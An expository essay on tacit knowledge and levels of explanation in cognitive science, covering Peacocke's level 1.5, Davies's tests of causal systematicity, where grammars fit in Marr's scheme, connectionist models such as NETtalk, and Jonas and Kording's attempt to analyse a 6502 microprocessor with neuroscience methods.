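A level 1.5 description distinguishes Ann's algorithm from Ben's by the information each draws on. Ben's algorithm draws on the information that a denotes John, as does any algorithm that looks up the same words in a different order. Ann's draws on the information that Fa is true if and only if John is bald, and on 99 other facts about whole sentences. Many algorithms can have the same level 1.5 description, and many level 1.5 descriptions can correspond to the same function in extension.

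Level 1.5 also provides a reply to Wright's footnote. If Ben's state for a carried the information that a denotes Harry, ten sentences would change their meaning for him in predictable ways. Fa would be about whether Harry is bald, Ga about whether Harry is happy, and so on. Wright states in the footnote that the ten sentences have a common cause, but not how they would change if that cause were different. Wright could add the ten predictions one by one, but they all already follow from Ben's single entry for a.

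Peacocke meant the level to cover perception as well as language. To see how it might, imagine a visual system that judges how far away people are from how large they look. For small angles, measured in radians,

distance ≈ height ÷ visual angle,

so a person 1.8 metres tall who takes up an angle of 0.06 is about 30 metres away, and one who takes up 0.03 is about 60 metres away. One system might draw on the information that people are about 1.8 metres tall and divide by the angle. Another might have a long table that pairs each angle with a distance. They could agree about every person they saw. But suppose both systems had to adjust to a population half as tall. The dividing system would need to change one number to halve all its estimates, while the other would have to change every entry in its table. The dividing system could also do its division in several ways, for example by subtracting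 logarithms, without any change in the information it drew on.

Peacocke's *informational criterion* applies the idea to grammar. On this criterion, a rule of grammar is psychologically real for a speaker if the algorithm or mechanism behind the speaker's use of language draws on the information the rule states. Sorting sentences correctly isn't enough to make a rule psychologically real, but the speaker doesn't have to be able to state the rule, and no step of the algorithm has to correspond to it.

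### Learning, loss and revision

Evans thought that a good enough theory of the speaker's brain would let us decide between Ann's theory and Ben's. He suggested that, until we had one, we look at how people learn and lose a language.

Suppose both speakers start with ten sentences, Fa, Gb and so on to Oj, which contain each word exactly once. If Ben can tell the names from the predicates, he can understand the other ninety sentences without having heard them, while Ann can understand only the ten. If damage makes Ben forget what a means, he loses ten sentences at once, and if he forgets both a and F he loses nineteen, whereas Ann can lose any one sentence and keep the rest.

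Martin Davies developed Evans's account in a 1987 paper, which Jane Heal (1994) called the best account of tacit knowledge then available. Davies required the causes of a speaker's understanding to match the structure of the theory. If an axiom is needed to derive the meanings of a group of sentences, the speaker must have a *causal common factor* for that group, a single internal state or mechanism that helps produce the understanding of every sentence in it.

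But a common factor is not enough by itself. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning* (2020), a blog post on the debate, describes an example Davies used to show this. Ann's hundred entries could be stored in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that need two kinds of nutrient to keep working, one supplied row by row and the other column by column. If the supply to one row failed, Ann would forget all ten sentences containing a, just as Ben would, but she would still have a hundred separate entries. The nutrient would have kept the cells working whatever they contained, so it has nothing to do with the information that a denotes John.

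Davies therefore turned to how speakers revise what they know. If Ann discovers that a denotes Harry in the sentence Fa, her nutrients will not cause her to revise her interpretation of the other nine sentences. Ben would correct his entry for a, which would change his interpretation of all ten sentences together.

Revision can also distinguish Ben from a third speaker, Cara, who has ten entries for names and ten for predicates but no combining rule. Instead, each of her predicate entries specifies how the predicate combines with a name. Her entry for F is "A sentence that couples F with a name is true if and only if the thing that the name denotes is bald". She has 20 entries to Ben's 21, which is the difference referred to in the subtitle of Davies's paper, "Can a Five Per Cent Difference Matter?" Ben and Cara would learn new sentences equally well, and either would lose ten sentences by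 forgetting a word. But if they discovered that coupling a predicate with a name describes how a person was yesterday, not how they are today, Ben would need to change only his combining rule, whereas Cara would have to change all ten of her predicate entries.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 100 | 21 | 20 |
| Changes needed to make a denote Harry | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes needed to make every sentence about yesterday | 100 | 1 | 10 |

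*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning* asks whether another version of the nutrient story could get around the test of revision. One easily can if Ann has a copying mechanism that detects when she changes one sentence containing a and makes the same change in the other nine. She will then revise her entries as Ben does, and if she still has her nutrients, she will also lose sentences as he does. But when she hears Fa, she still looks up a single entry for the whole sentence. If an investigator switched off the copying and altered that entry, only that sentence would change its meaning.

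The copying mechanism does have to respond to which sentences contain the word *a*, so there is a good case for saying that Ann draws on information about words when she revises her entries, but not when she understands a sentence. A claim at level 1.5 has to specify which process it is about, because the process that fills a store can use information that another process never uses. Wright thought Evans was wrong to let the brain sciences settle the matter, since scientists would use evidence about learning and loss to decide how to divide the brain into states in the first place. They may well begin that way, but in Ann's case the behavioural evidence would mislead them about how she understands sentences, and only examining her brain would correct the mistake.

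### What Marr's first level already contained

So far, level 1 has mostly meant a function in extension, which leaves out what *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* calls the "why" aspect of Marr's level. In Marr's theory of stereo vision, the "why" consists of facts about surfaces, and his first algorithm relied on those facts to match the two images. If the computational level already includes the assumptions a system relies on, Peacocke's level 1.5 might seem unnecessary.

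But a system does not always draw on the facts that make its computation appropriate. Addition suits a cash register partly because shoppers expect the order of their goods to make no difference to the bill, yet the register can add prices one after another without drawing on any information about order. A system can also draw on false information. The visual system that divides 1.8 metres by an angle would still use that height in a playground full of small children, where it would explain the system's mistakes but not justify its answers.

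We could imagine a huge table that listed the correct matches for every pair of stereo images. It would compute the same function as Marr's algorithm, and the same facts about surfaces would make that function a good one to compute. But a system that looked up its answers in the table would not be drawing on the smoothness of surfaces. Marr's computational theory therefore suggests what information a system might use, and the further claim that the system does use it needs its own evidence. Marr often made both claims together, and could do so without much confusion because he usually had a particular algorithm in mind.

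Linguists often stretch level 1 to cover the further claim as well. *Linguistics from a Marrian perspective 2* discusses two ways to spell out the meaning of "Most of the dots are yellow":

number of yellow dots > number of dots − number of yellow dots

number of yellow dots > number of dots that are not yellow

With ten dots, six of them yellow, the first comparison is 6 > 10 − 6 and the second is 6 > 4. The two agree for any finite number of dots, but only the second requires a count of the dots that are not yellow. Paul Pietroski and colleagues argued for the first from evidence about how people compare quantities in visual tasks. The post describes this as a question about level 1, on the assumption that the representations at levels 1 and 2 match closely. In Peacocke's terms it is a question about level 1.5. It is more interesting than Evans's because it concerns a real word and people's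 performance provides evidence about the answer.

### Whether the information needs a language of thought

Peacocke claimed that level 1.5 does not require a *language of thought*, a system of inner symbols that combine much as words do. On his view, Ben's 21 entries need not be sentences in his head. Jerry Fodor had argued in 1975 that people think in such a language.

Edward Stabler had already raised similar doubts about grammar in 1983, when he questioned whether a brain that obeys a grammar must also represent it. Morton, in *On levels*, a commentary on Stabler's article, agreed that a true theory of grammar would not specify how people process sentences, and added that the terms of the grammar need not correspond directly to parts of the processing system. Another commentary compared two kinds of video game machine. An arcade machine built for Pac-Man can play nothing else unless someone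 alters its circuits, while a home console plays whatever cartridge its owner puts in. The rules of the game shape what happens in both, but the arcade machine has them built into its wiring.

A mechanical cash register is a more exact example of the point about information. When the units wheel passes 9, a lever advances the tens wheel one notch. The lever is a causal common factor in every sum that carries from units to tens. If an engineer fitted a units wheel with eight notches and made the lever act after 7, the machine would carry at eight in all of those sums. It seems fair to say that the register draws on the information that ten units make one ten, although that fact is not inscribed anywhere in the machine.

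Víctor Verdejo, in *The Commitment to LOT*, charges Peacocke with inconsistency. He argues that anyone who takes inner states with content to be real causes of behaviour is committed to a language of thought. The example of Ben gives the charge some support. Ben's state for a makes the same contribution to his understanding of each of ten sentences, and his state for F makes the same contribution to his understanding of each sentence in another group of ten, with Fa in both groups. So the state he ends up in when he hears Fa must share one feature with the one he ends up in when he hears Ga, and another with the one he ends up in when he hears Fb. Parts that recombine in this way are a large part of what Fodor meant by a language of thought. Fodor's hypothesis doesn't require the rules for handling symbols to be written out, so it isn't enough for Peacocke to reply that Ben's rule might be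 built in like the register's lever.

But the argument depends on how Ben's sentences are built, and level 1.5 also applies to abilities that don't involve sentences. The visual system that stores a typical height and divides it by an angle needs quantities that stand for height, angle and distance, but it doesn't need symbols that combine into new symbols. If Verdejo's conclusion is that every system with a level 1.5 explanation has a language of thought, this seems to be a counterexample, unless we call any state with content a symbol in a language, which would make the hypothesis nearly trivial. Verdejo's argument is stronger for language, where the evidence for common factors is also evidence of structure in the states that the factors help to produce. Davies later relied on a similar connection when he denied that certain neural networks have tacit knowledge.

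### Where a grammar belongs

Peacocke's criterion was meant for real grammars, and people have long disagreed about where these fit in Marr's scheme. Marr called Chomsky's theory of grammar a true computational theory, and in 1982 Chomsky agreed that the study of grammar was at that level. By 1995 he was saying that Marr's levels "do not apply here at all". In a 2023 book with several colleagues, he placed our knowledge of language at the computational level but denied that it has any algorithm.

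Mallory argues that a generative grammar, a set of rules that builds the sentences of a language, does not belong at any of Marr's three levels. The computational level describes a process by its inputs and outputs, whereas a grammar describes what a speaker knows (*competence*), as distinct from what the speaker does with that knowledge (*performance*). For example, a linguist's derivation of "The cat likes the dog" first combines "the" with "dog", then adds "likes", and finally joins "likes the dog" to "the cat". A listener hears the words in nearly the opposite order and has to start with "the cat". The linguist also starts with words already labelled with their grammatical properties, while the listener starts with sounds and has to work out which labels apply.

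Mallory's other reason is that arithmetic doesn't depend on cash registers, whereas most generative linguists believe that the structure of a sentence depends on speakers' grammars. We can check a register against arithmetic and find that it is broken. If the linguists are right, there is nothing outside a speaker's grammar to check it against, so it makes no sense to say that the grammar computes the wrong function.

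One response is to treat the grammar as a very abstract description of what a speaker can do, like the axioms of arithmetic. Mallory replies that we cannot infer a machine's abilities from such a description. Axioms yield theorems only with rules of inference, but a register can add without being able to draw logical inferences. A machine that multiplies by Karatsuba's method must be able to add, because addition is one of the steps. But we could not infer this from the fact that textbooks often define multiplication in terms of addition, since it can also be defined without addition.

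Level 1.5 seems a much better fit. Mallory considers the view that a grammar specifies information used by a *parser*, the process that works out the structure of a sentence. Take the rule that a noun phrase can consist of a determiner, such as "the", and a noun. On this view the rule is more like a database entry, which the parser can use at any point in the sentence, than an instruction to build a noun phrase. That deals with the problem of order, because information need not be in the same order as the steps that use it. Ben's rule for combining words is just as real if he looks up the words first.

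The view also considerably weakens Mallory's other objection. Even if nothing outside a speaker's grammar could show that the grammar is mistaken, we can still use the grammar to show that the parser has made a mistake. Many people who read "The horse raced past the barn fell" take "raced" to be the main verb and are baffled when they reach "fell". With help, they can see that the sentence means that the horse which someone raced past the barn fell, so they misread it by the standards of their own grammar. We can therefore treat the parser as a process with its own task at Marr's computational level, and the grammar as information that the parser uses and sometimes misapplies.

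It is less clear how much of a linguist's grammar the parser would draw on. Many linguists now describe sentences as built by an operation called *merge*, which joins two items, such as "the" and "dog", into a larger one. Mallory looks at a parser that Stabler designed for such a grammar. The parser starts from the top of the sentence's structure and predicts what will come below, so it does not perform merge in the order of the linguist's derivation. It uses each word's grammatical features, which are the features the word would need if merge were building the sentence. Given these features, we can describe how the parser uses the grammar without mentioning merge. If people parse this way, then by Peacocke's criterion the features are psychologically real, but merge is only a device that linguists use to work out what the features are.

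Mallory tentatively favours this reading, but acknowledges that it leaves open why the brain would store features that suit merge, rather than those that make parsing as easy as possible, if merge does not build sentences in the brain. Ad Neeleman and Hans van de Koot avoid this problem in *Theoretical validity and psychological reality of the grammatical code* (2010) by rejecting a separate store. They argue that the grammar and the systems that use language are the same object at different levels of description. Merge would then be an abstract description of what the parser does, although Mallory points out that merge still starts at the wrong end of the sentence.

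To decide between these views, we need to know whether people who lose or revise one piece of grammatical information change how they handle all the sentences that depend on it. Finding a grammar that sorts more sentences correctly wouldn't settle the question, just as asking what Fa means wouldn't separate Ann from Ben. Wright complained in 1986 that philosophers working on theories of meaning had largely done without this kind of evidence. They took their categories of words mainly from the logician Gottlob Frege and relied on speakers' intuitions about meaning, without checking which new sentences learners could understand or which sentences people stopped understanding at the same time.

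## Connectionist networks and the order of explanation, 1985–1998

While philosophers argued about speakers like Ann and Ben, psychologists were building networks that learned to handle words, and they could look inside these networks for the causes of the networks' behavior. The approach is called *connectionism* because it locates a system's knowledge mainly in the strengths of the connections between simple units. Networks as such posed no problem for Marr, whose first stereo algorithm with Poggio was a network. But he and Poggio had chosen its connections to enforce uniqueness and continuity, whereas training set the connection strengths in many of the new networks. People disagreed about which of Marr's levels these trained networks belonged to.

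### A dispute about memory

In 1985 James McClelland and David Rumelhart proposed that human memory is *distributed*, meaning that each memory involves many connections and each connection contributes to many memories. The psychologist Donald Broadbent agreed that this was probably true, but thought that psychological evidence had no bearing on it. He placed psychology at the computational level and the question of distributed storage at the implementational level. He added that a system with a separate place for each memory can compute anything a distributed system can.

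Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed!*, replied that Broadbent had left out Marr's middle level, the algorithmic level. Their model belonged there because it specified how memory represents information and what procedures store and retrieve it. Psychologists also work at this level when they ask how long a task takes, which problems are hard, and how performance declines in bad conditions. They therefore gain little from knowing that the two kinds of system can compute the same things.

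The main rival to Rumelhart and McClelland's model was John Morton's logogen model of 1969. A logogen is a detector for a single word, and each use makes it easier to trigger again, which explains why people recognize a word more readily the second time. But the benefit also depends on whether the word appears in the same form both times, such as print or speech, so it seemed that each word might need several logogens. Rumelhart and McClelland asked whether a word had one, three, or "perhaps two and a half". The question doesn't arise in their own model, because a repeated word is easier to recognize to the extent that it produces the same pattern of activity as before.

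Rumelhart and McClelland suspected that Broadbent had another sense of "level" in mind. Many of their colleagues compared the logogen model to a program in Pascal, a language that people can read fairly easily, and the network to the same program in assembly code, which spells out much smaller steps. If that comparison were right, there would seem to be little reason to study the network. Rumelhart and McClelland answered that the two programs are sure to match exactly only when a compiler has produced the assembly code from the Pascal. Someone who writes directly in assembly code can write many programs that no Pascal program would compile into. Human memory was not compiled from a psychologist's model, so there may be no simpler description that fits it exactly.

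They preferred a comparison with physics that Paul Smolensky had suggested to them. Newtonian mechanics is often much easier to use than quantum field theory and makes the same predictions over a wide range, but it is an approximation that breaks down in some conditions. Logogens might similarly approximate what a distributed network does.

By Marr's definitions, Rumelhart and McClelland were right about the level of their model. Their comparison with physics is harder to justify. Physicists know where Newton's theory fails because they have a well-tested theory underneath it, whereas psychologists were still arguing about whether memory worked like these networks at all.

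### Learning to pronounce English

English spelling is a good test for connectionism because it has many regularities and many exceptions. The *a* is long in "gave" and "brave" but not in "have". A commercial system called DECtalk looked up common and irregular words in a table and applied rules to the rest. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) trained a network called NETtalk to do the same job without giving it either.

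NETtalk takes in seven letters at a time and produces the sound of the middle one. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. These feed 80 *hidden units*, which are neither inputs nor outputs, and those feed 26 output units. The output units stand for features such as whether the speaker makes a sound with the lips, how high a vowel is, and where the stress falls. The network has 18,629 adjustable weights, counting a threshold for every unit. The weights started as small random numbers, and after each word the training procedure adjusted them to bring the output closer to the correct pronunciation.

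The researchers trained NETtalk on a child's recorded speech. At first it produced one vowel for all vowels and one consonant for all consonants, so it seemed to babble. After ten passes through the text, listeners could understand it. A version with 120 hidden units learned to produce 98% of the sounds in the 1,000 most common English words correctly. It then got 77% right across a dictionary of 20,012 words, most of which were not in its training set.

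Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that the network could store about 80,000 bits, while the dictionary took up nearly 2,000,000, so it could not have memorized the whole dictionary. But the network they went on to analyse had trained on only 1,000 words, about a twentieth of the dictionary. Those words would take up about 100,000 bits, which is close enough to 80,000 that the network could have memorized many of them. Its score on new words is better evidence that it did more than memorize, because a memorized table would have no entries for those words.

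To find out how NETtalk worked, Sejnowski and Rosenberg examined its hidden units. Any given input strongly activated about a fifth of them. One unit responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities and were hard to label, so they analyzed the whole layer. For each of the 79 pairings of a letter with a sound in the training words, such as *c* with a *k* sound, they calculated the average activation of each of the 80 hidden units. A *cluster analysis* then grouped the pairings with the most similar averages and combined the most similar groups into larger ones until all 79 pairings formed a single tree.

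The main division in the tree completely separated vowels from consonants. Within the vowels, pairings with the same letter tended to go together, while the consonants were grouped more by sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, and no unit in one network could be matched with a unit in another, but the trees were the same apart from some details. They concluded that the stable properties of a network belong to groups of units, and that the same might be true of the brain. If so, Barlow was wrong to look for the explanation of vision in single cells.

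We would expect some of this agreement however the network worked. In the output code that the researchers chose, almost every vowel turns on a unit for vowel height, and almost no consonant does. The hidden units have to produce these outputs, so they are likely to treat vowels and consonants differently. Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, raised a broader doubt about such cluster analyses. Steven Finch and Nick Chater had found linguistically meaningful categories using fairly simple statistics of text, which suggests that such categories may reflect the training data more than the network.

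The method also has the same weakness as a probe, because it describes activations without showing how they affect the output. Sejnowski and Rosenberg changed the weights at random to see how much damage the network could tolerate, but they did not, for example, replace the typical pattern for one pairing with the pattern for another and check whether the sound changed to match.

### Rules as implementations or approximations

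In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionism made sense only as a theory of how the brain implements a more traditional cognitive architecture. They agreed with most connectionists that minds have states that represent the world, but disagreed with them about whether these states have parts that combine according to rules, as in Fodor's language of thought.

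Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument was that thinking is *systematic*. Anyone who can think that the cat chased the dog can also think that the dog chased the cat. This is easy to explain if thoughts have parts, because both thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. Ben's understanding of sentences is systematic in this way. They thought that a network without structured representations would be like Ann, whose understanding is not systematic, because nothing in its design would guarantee that related abilities went together. A connectionist could build a network whose representations did have the right structure, but it would then be an implementation of the traditional theory, not an alternative to it.

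"Implementation" here needn't mean Marr's physical level. NETtalk ran as a simulation written in C on an ordinary computer, so its units were not physical parts like a cash register's wheels. Fodor and Pylyshyn count any level at which a system's states represent the world as a cognitive level. They could therefore accept that the brain is a connectionist network at some lower level and still deny that the mind is one.

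Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, rejected the idea that networks merely implement traditional programs. He thought the units of a network usually stand for features finer than the concepts we use to describe a task, so that many units together represent what a traditional program would represent with one symbol. At this finer level, the network satisfies many *soft constraints* at once instead of following traditional rules. Each constraint favors some results but can be overridden by the others. At the coarser level of concepts, the network may look as if it follows *hard rules*, which can't be overridden.

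The letter *c* shows how this could happen. It usually sounds like *s* before *e*, *i* or *y*, as in "city", and like *k* elsewhere, as in "cat". Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that NETtalk took longer to learn the *s* sound, which was about half as common in its training words, but eventually got it right every time. Now imagine a simpler network that chooses the *s* sound whenever this total is above zero:

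total = −2 + 4 (if the next letter is *e*, *i* or *y*) + small pushes from five other nearby letters

Suppose each small push lies between −0.5 and 0.5. In most words the pushes partly cancel out, so the total is close to 2 or −2 and the network follows the rule. But in "soccer", the second *c* sounds like *k* although an *e* comes next. If training had set the five pushes at −0.45 each, the total would be −2 + 4 − 2.25 = −0.25, and the network would get this exception right by the same process it uses for "city". The spelling rule would summarise the network's behaviour well, but no step of the process would apply it.

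Fodor and Pylyshyn had seen Smolensky's paper and were unimpressed by the finer level. They pointed out that units that stand for small features are still representations, and that traditional theorists had long used small features to explain speech and vision. This is a fair reply to the claim that fine-grained features are new, but it doesn't settle whether the rules are exact. If a network implements a set of rules in the way that compiled code implements a Pascal program, the rules should predict everything it does at that level, including its mistakes. If the rules only approximate the network, they will sometimes be wrong even when it is working normally. Researchers have to find out which is true of each network, because general arguments about minds can't settle it.

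A third option was to change Marr's levels. Horgan and Tienson (1994), in *A nonclassical framework for cognitive science*, let the middle level be any mathematical design that could produce the right transitions between cognitive states, not only an algorithm. The design might be a *dynamical system*, which has equations for how its state changes over time. We can describe Marr and Poggio's stereo network as an algorithm, by listing the steps that update its units, or as a dynamical system that moves from many possible matches towards a stable set. Widening the middle level accommodates networks, but researchers still have to find a useful description of what each one does.

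### When the theory comes last

Clark (1990), in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, argued that connectionism changes the relation between a theory of a task and the process that carries it out. Marr's method goes from the task to the algorithm, as in his work on stereo vision. Connectionists begin with only a rough idea of the task, which is enough to choose a network and collect examples. They train the network until it performs well, then analyse it to find out what it has learned. This analysis gives them the higher-level account that Marr wanted at the start.

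NETtalk fits this description well. It started with no information specific to English, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg could have trained it on any other language with the same letters and sounds. They found its groupings of vowels and consonants only by analyzing the network after it already worked.

They did know something about the task beforehand, though. They chose a window of seven letters partly because earlier research had measured how much a letter's neighbours reveal about its pronunciation and found that most of the information came from the nearest few. The output features came from phonetics. Marr wanted facts of this sort in a computational theory, so the order of explanation was only partly reversed.

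Marr's order had a practical advantage, even though a theory can be just as good if someone thinks of it late. Researchers who write down their assumptions first can catch a mistake like the one in Dev's stereo network before they build anything. Nobody writes down the assumptions of a trained network, so people may not find a mistake like the horse classifier's reliance on a watermark until they investigate how the network works.

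Clark was also concerned with *competence models*, such as a grammar or Ben's theory of meaning. These specify more than a function but less than an algorithm, because they describe what a class of algorithms have in common. They therefore serve much the same purpose as Peacocke's level 1.5. Traditional cognitive scientists expected the actual process to depend on explicit or tacit knowledge of the competence model, so that a correct model of what speakers know would help explain what they do.

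On Smolensky's view, which Clark calls "Newtonian", the model describes only an idealized part of a network's behaviour, and the network doesn't use the information in the model. Clark contrasts this with a "rogue" account, in which one of two systems, or one of two aspects of a single system, really does embody the model. DECtalk roughly fitted the rogue account, since its rules were a separate component from its table of words. Changing its rule for *c* would have changed the pronunciation of every word that relied on the rule. On the Newtonian account, we have no reason to expect a single change to a network to have such a neat effect.

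### Davies's three conditions

In the same year Martin Davies asked whether connectionist networks could have tacit knowledge. He took this to be weaker than having a rule written out inside the system but stronger than merely behaving as the rule says. Budding sets out his three conditions:

- *Semantic description*: the system's inputs and outputs must stand for something.
- *Causal systematicity*: when several input-output pairs share a pattern, one mechanism must help to produce all of them, as a causal common factor.
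- *Syntactic structure*: the inputs that share the pattern must also share a property that engages this mechanism.

"Syntactic" here refers to a physical property, unrelated to grammar, that determines what an input causes, as a key's shape determines which locks it opens.

NETtalk easily meets the condition of semantic description, since its inputs stand for letters and its outputs for sounds. Causal systematicity is harder to judge. In the imaginary network for *c*, the push of 4 would come from three separate weights if the letters *e*, *i* and *y* each had their own connection to the output. Changing the weight for *e* might make the network mispronounce "cent" but would not affect "city", so there would be a common factor for words with *ce* but none for the whole rule. Another network might pronounce every word the same way but have a hidden unit that responds to all three letters and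 supplies the same push. Changing the one connection from that unit could affect every word under the rule.

Davies denied that networks with distributed representations have the required syntactic structure. A traditional program uses the same symbol for coffee everywhere, but a network's pattern of activity for "coffee" may differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", because the surrounding words affect it. Davies argued that if the inputs about coffee share no property, nothing ensures that one mechanism handles them all. Without such a mechanism, the network lacks causal systematicity and therefore tacit knowledge.

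This argument faces a difficulty because one mechanism can respond to several patterns that have no part common to all of them. Suppose three units represent coffee as 110, 101 or 011, depending on the context, where 1 means that a unit is active. No unit is active in all three patterns, but another unit that responds when their total activation is above 1.5 will respond to every pattern, since each adds up to 2. Changing that unit's output would affect everything the network went on to do about coffee. Davies could reply that a total above 1.5 is itself a shared property. But then a distributed network can have syntactic structure, and we have to examine each network to see whether it does. Budding similarly argues against Davies that similar patterns can be enough in large language models, even if they are not identical.

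### Idealized theories and real systems

Franks (1995), in *On Explanation in the Cognitive Sciences*, argued that the traditional approach often failed even for traditional systems, where participants in the disputes over networks had assumed it worked. He criticized the "classical cascade", in which an explanation starts with a theory of what the system computes, then moves down to the algorithm and finally to the hardware. Franks thought that the cascade fails in particular when the theory at the top describes an idealized competence. Bechtel and Shagrir mention that some philosophers read Marr this way, placing competence at the computational level and actual performance at the two levels below.

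A cash register with six wheels is a simple example of the problem. According to arithmetic, 999,999 + 1 = 1,000,000, but the register shows 000,000. What it really computes is

(a + b) mod 1,000,000,

the remainder after dividing the sum by a million. If our theory is that the register computes a + b for all whole numbers, we may look for the algorithm by which it does so and find none, because no machine with six wheels could have one. Or we may write down an algorithm that does add all whole numbers, and work out what machinery would run it, but then we have explained a machine with unlimited wheels and not the one on the counter. In Franks's terms, the idealization either blocks the cascade or lets it through without explaining the real system.

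Grammar has many more cases like this. English grammar allows "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", meaning that the dog chased the cat, which bit the rat, which died. Hardly anyone can understand it at normal speed. A competence theory counts it as a sentence because the theory ignores the memory limits of the process in a listener's head.

Sarah Patterson replied in 1998 that neither competence nor performance involves idealization. She argued that they are separate systems and should not be fitted into a single explanation with several levels. We could then explain a speaker's knowledge of grammar separately from their understanding of sentences. Franks answered in *Idealizations, competence and explanation* (1999) that theories of both do contain idealizations, and that Patterson had drawn the boundaries between cognitive systems in the wrong place. He also thought that if competence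 and performance turned out to be levels of one system, the problem would return when anyone combined them in an explanation.

Patterson's proposal is quite plausible for grammar. Given time and a pencil, people can work out what happened to the rat, so they seem to have information that they failed to use properly at first. The proposal is much less plausible for the register, which has six wheels and no perfect adder besides them. NETtalk resembles the register because it goes from letters to sound in a single pass, with no separate store of rules to consult if the first answer is wrong. But anyone can tell from the number of wheels that the register will fail at a million, whereas Sejnowski and Rosenberg had to run words through NETtalk to find out where a spelling rule stops describing it.

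## What complete access to the hardware explains

Sejnowski and Rosenberg could read all of NETtalk's weights, but they still had to experiment to find out what the network had learned. Neuroscientists have far less access to the brain, and many of them hope that more complete recordings will show how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested this hope by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a machine that engineers already understood at all three of Marr's levels.

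### Three games on one chip

The machine was the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari Video Game System. The Visual6502 project had dissolved the casings of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and worked out how the chip's 3,510 main transistors, or electrical switches, are connected. A simulator based on this wiring diagram was accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor at every moment, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

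Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal. Each simulation covered ten seconds in which the game started up, and nobody played it.

Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether their methods would produce the account of the chip that engineering students learn. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, and fetches the next. An instruction might add the numbers in two registers, which are small data stores on the chip. An arithmetic unit does this with a row of one-bit adders. Each adder consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

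Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games when disabled, and 186 stopped only one.

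Donkey Kong is a program on a cartridge, and the transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use, so the usual reasoning is wrong to label some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". The other two games presumably didn't need the damaged operation before their first picture. Removing larger parts gives more sensible results, but not much more understanding. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an earlier thought experiment, a neuropsychologist studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and discovers that the display needs the video card, but not how the card works.

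Jonas and Kording also looked for the kind of tuning Hubel and Wiesel had found in nerve cells. They compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the pixel the machine had just drawn. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels. The paper shows five of them, and none is directly involved in setting pixel brightness. Their tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

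Other methods combined the activity of many transistors. As with neurons, most pairs were only weakly correlated, although larger groups were clearly coordinated. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms much like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording then tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict activity in another. The test correctly suggested that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip collects its results, but for Pitfall it did not detect the accumulator's influence on the registers.

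The most successful method summarized the activity of all the transistors as a combination of six patterns. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock or the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, both of which are real parts of the design. But Jonas and Kording could identify these patterns only by comparing them with 25 signals whose purposes they already knew.

The chip is designed around instructions, but Jonas and Kording mostly related its transistors to games, pixels and one another. They concluded that neuroscientists could not understand the chip with their current methods, even with unlimited data.

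### Starting from the task

A month later, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues drew a different lesson in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*. They objected that ten seconds of a game nobody is playing hardly counts as behaviour. More importantly, Jonas and Kording had not tested any hypothesis about what the chip was doing, so "there is no conceptual structure in place". Recording a whole game and analyzing it with better algorithms wouldn't help, they argued, because researchers would find countless patterns and have no way to tell which ones mattered. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how shapes move on the screen, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and only then ask how the chip makes these things happen.

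Krakauer and colleagues support this approach with the example of the barn owl, which can locate sounds in complete darkness. A sound from the owl's left reaches its left ear slightly before its right. In 1948 Jeffress worked out how a system could use this delay. Signals from the two ears travel along lines of different lengths to a row of detectors, and each detector responds only when both signals arrive at the same time. When the left ear hears the sound first, the detector that responds has a longer line from the left ear than from the right, which offsets the delay. Biologists later found much the same arrangement in the owl's brain.

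Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, use the owl to contrast two ways of doing research. One is to ask what mechanism allows the owl to locate sounds. The other is to start with nerve fibres of varying lengths and ask what function they serve. Jonas and Kording's methods left them with the second kind of question about every transistor. But analysing the task isn't enough either, since gerbils locate sounds by a different algorithm. Jeffress's analysis gave biologists a hypothesis, and they needed recordings to find out which animals it was true of.

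The advice to start with the game is less convincing for this chip, because the task to analyze is running programs in general. The rules of Space Invaders are on the cartridge, and the same chip could run a payroll program. Someone who studied the game carefully might infer that something has to add points to the score. But they would have little reason to infer that the chip fetches and decodes instructions, because a machine built to play only Space Invaders wouldn't need to.

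Jonas and Kording came close to this answer. They wrote that removing transistors would have been far more informative if they had controlled exactly what code the chip was running, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known there were any. Suppose someone suspects the chip contains an adder and has the chip do nothing but add. In binary, 7 is 111, where the digits stand for a four, a two and a one. If damage to one transistor fixes the fours digit at 0, then 5 + 2 will come out as 3 instead of 7, while 1 + 2 will still be 3. A researcher could work out from these errors what the damaged part does, but could learn almost nothing about it from a game failing to start.

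NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests working upwards from single transistors instead. Researchers could apply voltages to one transistor until they understood it, do the same with a few transistors to identify the logic gates, and then move on to circuits such as adders. Jonas and Kording did not try this, and it might well succeed on a chip. But it depends on finding the boundaries of each module, and the post acknowledges that nobody knows whether the brain has such modules.

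### Weights or chips

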